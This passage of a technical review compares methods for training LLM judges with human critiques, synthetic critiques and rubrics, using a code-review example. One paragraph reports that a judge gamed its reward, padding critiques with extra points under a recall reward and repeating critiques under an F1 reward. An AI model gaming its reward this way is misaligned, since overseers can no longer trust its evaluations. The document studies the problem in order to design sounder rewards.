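Suppose a developer compares two review issues about the greeting code: the false null warning and the suggestion to turn "Hello, guest" into a named constant. The developer prefers the suggestion and writes "null one is wrong, see 12", which contains one core point. If the judge also prefers the suggestion and gives the developer's reason plus one of its own, $P$ is 1/2, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it adds two reasons of its own instead, $F_1$ is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus, even if both reasons are true.

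Wang and colleagues chose this comparison because, in their test on 49 critiques, models identified the sound ones much more reliably with it than by direct grading. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, gained the most. It got only 13 right by direct grading, far fewer than guessing would give, so it probably approved nearly everything. With a human critique for comparison, it got 36 right, as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro did without one.

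The judge learned to exploit the reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, extra points carried no penalty, so the judge learned to raise as many as it could, and its accuracy on benchmarks fell. With $F_1$, the judge began to repeat the same critique after long training, so the team had GPT-5 mini check for repetition before scoring.

### Items without a human critique

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 answer pairs in the training data had a human critique. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a scorer, a copy of the judge that outputs a number instead of text. The scorer learned to predict rewards using the pairs with human critiques, and its predictions supplied the bonus for the other pairs. They kept updating the scorer throughout the judge's training because a fixed one became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

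Wang and colleagues tested giving the bonus only where a human critique exists. They split one dataset in half, gave the bonus on one half, and rewarded only the verdict on the other. The resulting judge did worse than one that never received a bonus. When the scorer supplied bonuses for the second half, average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.5% for one base model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another. They attribute the poor result to conflicting reward signals. That can't be the full explanation, because the training method compares evaluations only with others of the same item, so a bonus on one item doesn't directly count against another. Teams whose developers mostly vote without comment may also get a worse judge if they give the bonus only where critiques exist.

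In the main experiment, a judge with 7 billion parameters reportedly averaged 0.6158 on seven benchmarks when only its verdicts earned rewards, and 0.6481 with the full method. However, the seven scores printed for the full method average 0.634, and the table's other averages are correct, so the gain is probably 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2. The score rose on every benchmark.

The critiques also became more specific. The full judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. It wrote "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train another model. The model trained with the full judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, a bigger advantage than the benchmark scores would suggest.

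### Turning human critiques into rubrics

From a single bonus, the judge can learn only whether its critique was good enough, not which point it missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the points separate.

They began with 12,000 answer pairs that had human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model, turned each critique into a rubric, a short list of points that a good critique of that pair should cover. Li and colleagues used these rubrics to train a rubric writer, which sees the question and the answers but not the human critique. They also trained a checker, which compares the judge's critique with a rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique's score is

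$$\text{Keypoint-}F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

For the two review issues about the greeting code, the marks might look like this:

| Point in the rubric | Judge's critique | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The null warning is false, because line 12 returns first | "Line 12 already handles null" | Matched |
| The constant is only a minor improvement | "The constant fixes a serious bug" | Incorrect |
| The constant is easy to add | Nothing | Missing |

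The score is 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. If the judge had omitted the claim about a serious bug, two points would be missing and none incorrect, and the score would be 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. An evaluation with the right verdict gets a reward of 1 plus half its score, so the false claim lowers the reward from 1.25 to 1.2. A false claim about something outside the rubric doesn't lower the reward, whereas in RM-NLHF any extra core point lowers $F_1$.

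If all eight evaluations of an item reach the wrong verdict, their rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing. Li and colleagues also use the marks in this case. They show the judge one of its failed critiques with the marks, but without the right verdict, and let it try again. A successful attempt replaces the failed one.

The rubric writer also produces rubrics for another 48,000 pairs that have human preferences but no human critiques, and it keeps learning while the judge trains. Its reward is higher when its rubric gives better scores to critiques with the right verdict than to those with the wrong one. On the original 12,000 pairs, its rubric also has to rank the critiques in the same order as the rubric based on the human critique. The finished judge doesn't need the rubric writer or the checker.

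### Imitating critiques compared with checking against them

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with several alternatives, including their own run of RM-NLHF and an earlier method, RC-GRPO, which also rewards agreement with human reasons. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training | Use of human critiques | Pairs available | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
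| None | None | 0 | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| SFT on human critiques | Text to imitate | 12,000 | 61.41% | 65.20% |
| DPO on the judge's own evaluations | None | 60,000 | 65.83% | 66.86% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | None | 60,000 | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| RC-GRPO | Reference | 12,000 | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| RM-NLHF | Reference | 60,000 | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | Reference | 60,000 | 69.22% | 70.32% |

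The SFT row is the closest to Meta's approach. Imitating human critiques lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5 points and raised the larger one's by 2.1. Even on new pairs from the dataset that supplied the critiques, the smaller model gained only 0.2 points, while the larger one gained 3.

This is only limited evidence against imitation, because the SFT judge trained on a fifth as much data as most of the others. RC-GRPO trained on the same 12,000 pairs as SFT and scored 4.5 and 1.4 points higher. But RC-GRPO also rewards correct verdicts, and the table has no judge trained on verdicts alone for those pairs, so its use of the critiques may not explain its advantage. The SFT targets were also the annotators' own words, so the result doesn't test Meta's approach of training on rewritten remarks.

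RM-NLHF did about as well as reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, slightly better with one base model and slightly worse with the other. This makes the gain that Wang and colleagues reported look less reliable, although a competitor testing the method may not have used its best settings.

EnGRICH's lead of about 3 points is more convincing, though human critiques don't account for all of it. In tests on the larger model, Li and colleagues stopped training the rubric writer once it had learned from the human critiques, and the judge's average fell to 66.7%, below the 67.4% of a judge trained on verdicts alone. Using rubrics only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques also gave 67.4%. Rubrics therefore helped only when they covered the other 48,000 pairs too and the rubric writer kept learning from preferences. Human critiques did contribute, since raising their number from none to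 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, with the same 60,000 preferences, improved both accuracy and critique quality.

EnGRICH still uses synthetic labels. Qwen3.7-Max wrote the rubrics used to train the rubric writer, and it could misread a critique or add a reason of its own, just as Meta's rewriter could. But a misread critique does less damage here than it would as a training target, because the judge never has to reproduce the rubrics' wording and the bonus can make up at most a third of the judge's reward.

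### Critiques without human words

Human critiques may not be necessary. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the model from which Meta built its code review pipeline, write ten critiques of each answer in a set of preference pairs. Each critique came with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average score. Llama then either summarized the critiques of each answer or selected the two it rated highest. Finally, they trained the model to write a critique and then output a score. They call this system Critic-RM.

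RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A standard reward model trained on the same preferences as Critic-RM picked the better answer 86.4% of the time. Critic-RM reached 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with the highest-rated critiques. With a tenth of the preference data, it still beat the standard model.

This filter depends on the model agreeing with people for the right reasons. Llama without further training was right 84.0% of the time on RewardBench. If it picked at random whenever it couldn't determine the answer, about 19% of its correct verdicts would be right by chance. The estimated share on developers' votes at Meta is 79%. Critic-RM's filter would therefore probably have kept many unsound critiques in Meta's data, although averaging ten scores would reduce the noise somewhat.

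In the Cohere study *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025) added critiques from other models to the answers that a reward model scored. With critiques from Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 preference pairs were about as effective as 90,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, they were as effective as more than 200,000, so Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs.

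However, the reward model also received GPT-4 Turbo's critiques during the test. Some of the gain therefore came from GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of the test answers, and a team would have to keep paying for these critiques after training.

Poor critiques from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy from 60% to 39% on safety and from 55% to 43% on reasoning. Critiques also helped less when the reward model started from a model that had already trained on many preferences. On the PandaLM benchmark, one such model scored 63% without critiques and at most 55% with critiques from any of six models. Leading general models in late 2026 have had far more training of this kind, so they may have little to gain from another model's critiques.

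Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, tried to avoid the mistakes of any single critic by having four models, including GPT-4, each list the flaws in an answer. The models worked separately because showing them each other's critiques tended to influence their own. GPT-4 then sorted every point into one of seven quality categories and merged the good points into a final critique.

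A model trained on about 32,000 of these merged critiques outperformed models trained on datasets three and eight times as large. After reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 75.7 on a test of critique accuracy, close to GPT-4's 78.8. However, GPT-4 made the final decision on every point, so merging could correct the other models' mistakes more easily than GPT-4's own.

The case for critiques like these is strong when the question is whether code is correct. They cost little to generate, every issue can have one, and a current model will often identify something like placement new when the developer doesn't. But agreement among four models that a docstring is incomplete doesn't show whether the developers at a particular company care.

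### Keeping the critiques that help

Another way to judge a critique is to test whether it helps a model improve the output. Lan and colleagues used this test to choose pairs of better and worse critiques for reinforcement learning. Four small models each revised an answer eight times with each critique. The team scored the revisions with a reward model or, for mathematics, by checking them against the correct answer, and kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average.

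In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model critiques the answer, and the strong model revises its answer. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. They added the rubric check because a model can reach the right answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique.

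The rubric check matters because the first answer may already have been correct. If the strong model would be right half the time with no critique, about half of all useless critiques would pass the first condition. A team could measure the effect more directly by having the model revise each answer several times with the critique and several times without it:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{critique}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no critique}).$$

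This takes more computation, but it depends less on another model's opinion of what is useful.

Jin and colleagues used the surviving critiques to train the strong model rather than a judge. Its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the last round of training, so the benefit there is doubtful.

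In code review, this kind of filter could work for claims about correctness. Given the critique "line 12 already returns when user is null", the code review model should withdraw its null warning. The team can confirm this by running `greet` with an unknown id and checking that it doesn't crash.

Matters of taste have no such test. Suppose the critique is "this docstring complaint is too trivial to raise", and the code review model withdraws the complaint. The only evidence that this was an improvement is the developer's thumbs down on the complaint, and any critique that makes the model withdraw it would fit that vote equally well, even one that gives an invented reason. A rubric check for relevance wouldn't catch an invented reason. A reward model's score, which Lan and colleagues used when there was no known answer, would favor whatever the reward model scores highly over what the developers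 prefer.

### Which method suits short and scarce feedback

When developer feedback is short and hard to get, it is probably most useful as a reference for checking the judge's critiques. "See 12" is a poor text to imitate, but it is enough to check whether the judge noticed line 12. The judge can write the rest of the critique itself, without attributing it to the developer. The published tests compared two answers, while Meta's judge assesses one issue at a time. However, the rewards only require a verdict that can be marked right or wrong, and a vote is enough for that.

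EnGRICH's score suits short remarks better than RM-NLHF's. A developer who gives one reason may have had others, and EnGRICH doesn't penalize the judge for finding them. But a rubric with one point can score only 0 or 1, so a judge that misstates the point scores no lower than one that omits it.

Votes without written feedback also need rubrics, because in both papers rewarding critiques only on items with human critiques worked no better than rewarding verdicts alone. The model would have to invent these rubrics and could also miss the developer's real reason, but the rubrics would affect only the bonus.

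None of this has been proven on feedback like Meta's. Li and colleagues' smallest set of human critiques had 3,000, nearly twice Meta's 1,600, and came from annotators explaining their preferences, not from busy developers. Wang and colleagues warn that their method needs high-quality critiques, and that critiques from one population may not suit another with different preferences.

A team in Meta's position should therefore start with reinforcement learning on all its votes. This needs no remarks and gave about half of EnGRICH's total improvement over the untrained models. The team can then add the remarks as references and keep them only if the judge improves. If it has only a few hundred usable remarks, it would probably do better to save them all for testing whether the judge's reasons match the developers'.
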